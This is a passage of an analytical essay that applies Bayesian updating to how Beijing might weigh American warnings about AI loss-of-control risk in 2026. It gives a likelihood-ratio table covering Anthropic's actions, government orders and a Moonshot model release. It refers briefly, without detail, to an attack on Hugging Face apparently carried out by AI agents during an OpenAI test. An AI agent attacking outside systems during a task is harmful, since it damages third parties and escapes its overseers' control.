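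The Chinese company Moonshot also acted. When it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. The sacrifice was small and concerned misuse rather than loss of control. But Moonshot had no obvious interest in making American warnings look credible, and it made its product slightly worse at something some customers would pay for.

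Beijing could therefore reject Amodei as a messenger and still take the danger seriously. It is harder to say how much the American warnings contributed, because Chinese officials had listed loss of control among AI's risks since 2024, and by November the attack on Hugging Face was also widely known.

### Updating through the year

The table applies the ratings to a state that gave the claim a 10% probability at the start of June. The last column multiplies the ratios as if the signals were independent.

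| Signal | Who bore the cost | What outsiders could check | Likelihood ratio (a judgment) | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's call, June 4 | Nobody | Little of Anthropic's own data | Near 1 (1.2) | 12% |
| Commerce Department's order, June 12 | Anthropic and its customers | That access ended | Near 1 (1.1) | 13% |
| Hugging Face attack and METR's report | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Much of it, through three investigators | Large (4) | 37% |
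| Amodei's essay, September 12 | Nobody yet | Not the forecast | Near 1 (1.2) | 41% |
| Anthropic's commitment to evaluators | Anthropic | Whether evaluators had access | Modest (1.5) | 51% |
| Trump's remarks, September 13 | Nobody | Nothing | Near 1 (0.9) | 49% |
| White House accord, September 29 | Almost nobody | The text | Near 1 (1.0) | 49% |
| Training delay and waiting period, November 30 | Anthropic and its shareholders | Little, unless evaluators report | Modest (1.3) | 55% |

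A rise from 10% to 55% is too large because the signals are not independent. Four of the eight came from Anthropic, and all four express one belief held by the same small group of people. The likelihood ratios of these four multiply to 2.8.

A better method starts by estimating how reliable that belief is. Suppose Anthropic's leaders, having seen the public evidence, would conclude that the danger is serious in 80% of the worlds where it is and 40% of the worlds where it isn't. The second figure is high because the company attracts people who already fear AI. Even if Beijing knew for certain that the leaders believed the danger was serious, the likelihood ratio would be only 2.

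Beijing sees only their actions. Say that a company with this belief would take all four steps with probability 60%, and one without it with probability 20%. The probability of seeing the four steps is then

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52 if the danger is real

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36 if it is not

The ratio is about 1.4, half of what multiplication gave. With the other ratings unchanged, the whole sequence has a ratio of 5.7 and raises the probability of danger from 10% to 39%. The Hugging Face attack alone would have raised it to 31%, so everything American leaders said and did in those six months adds only about 8 percentage points.

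The result is most sensitive to the ratio for the attack. A skeptic might lower it from 4 to 2, thinking that OpenAI's test encouraged the agents' behavior or that the investigators read too much into the transcripts. The final probability would then be 24%. The starting probability matters too. With the original ratios, a state that began at 2% would end at about 10%.

Beijing should be careful about adding the Qiushi essay to this total. If its author was reacting to the Hugging Face attack, the essay mostly repeats evidence Beijing has already counted. It would add more if it drew on tests of Chinese models that Americans have never seen.
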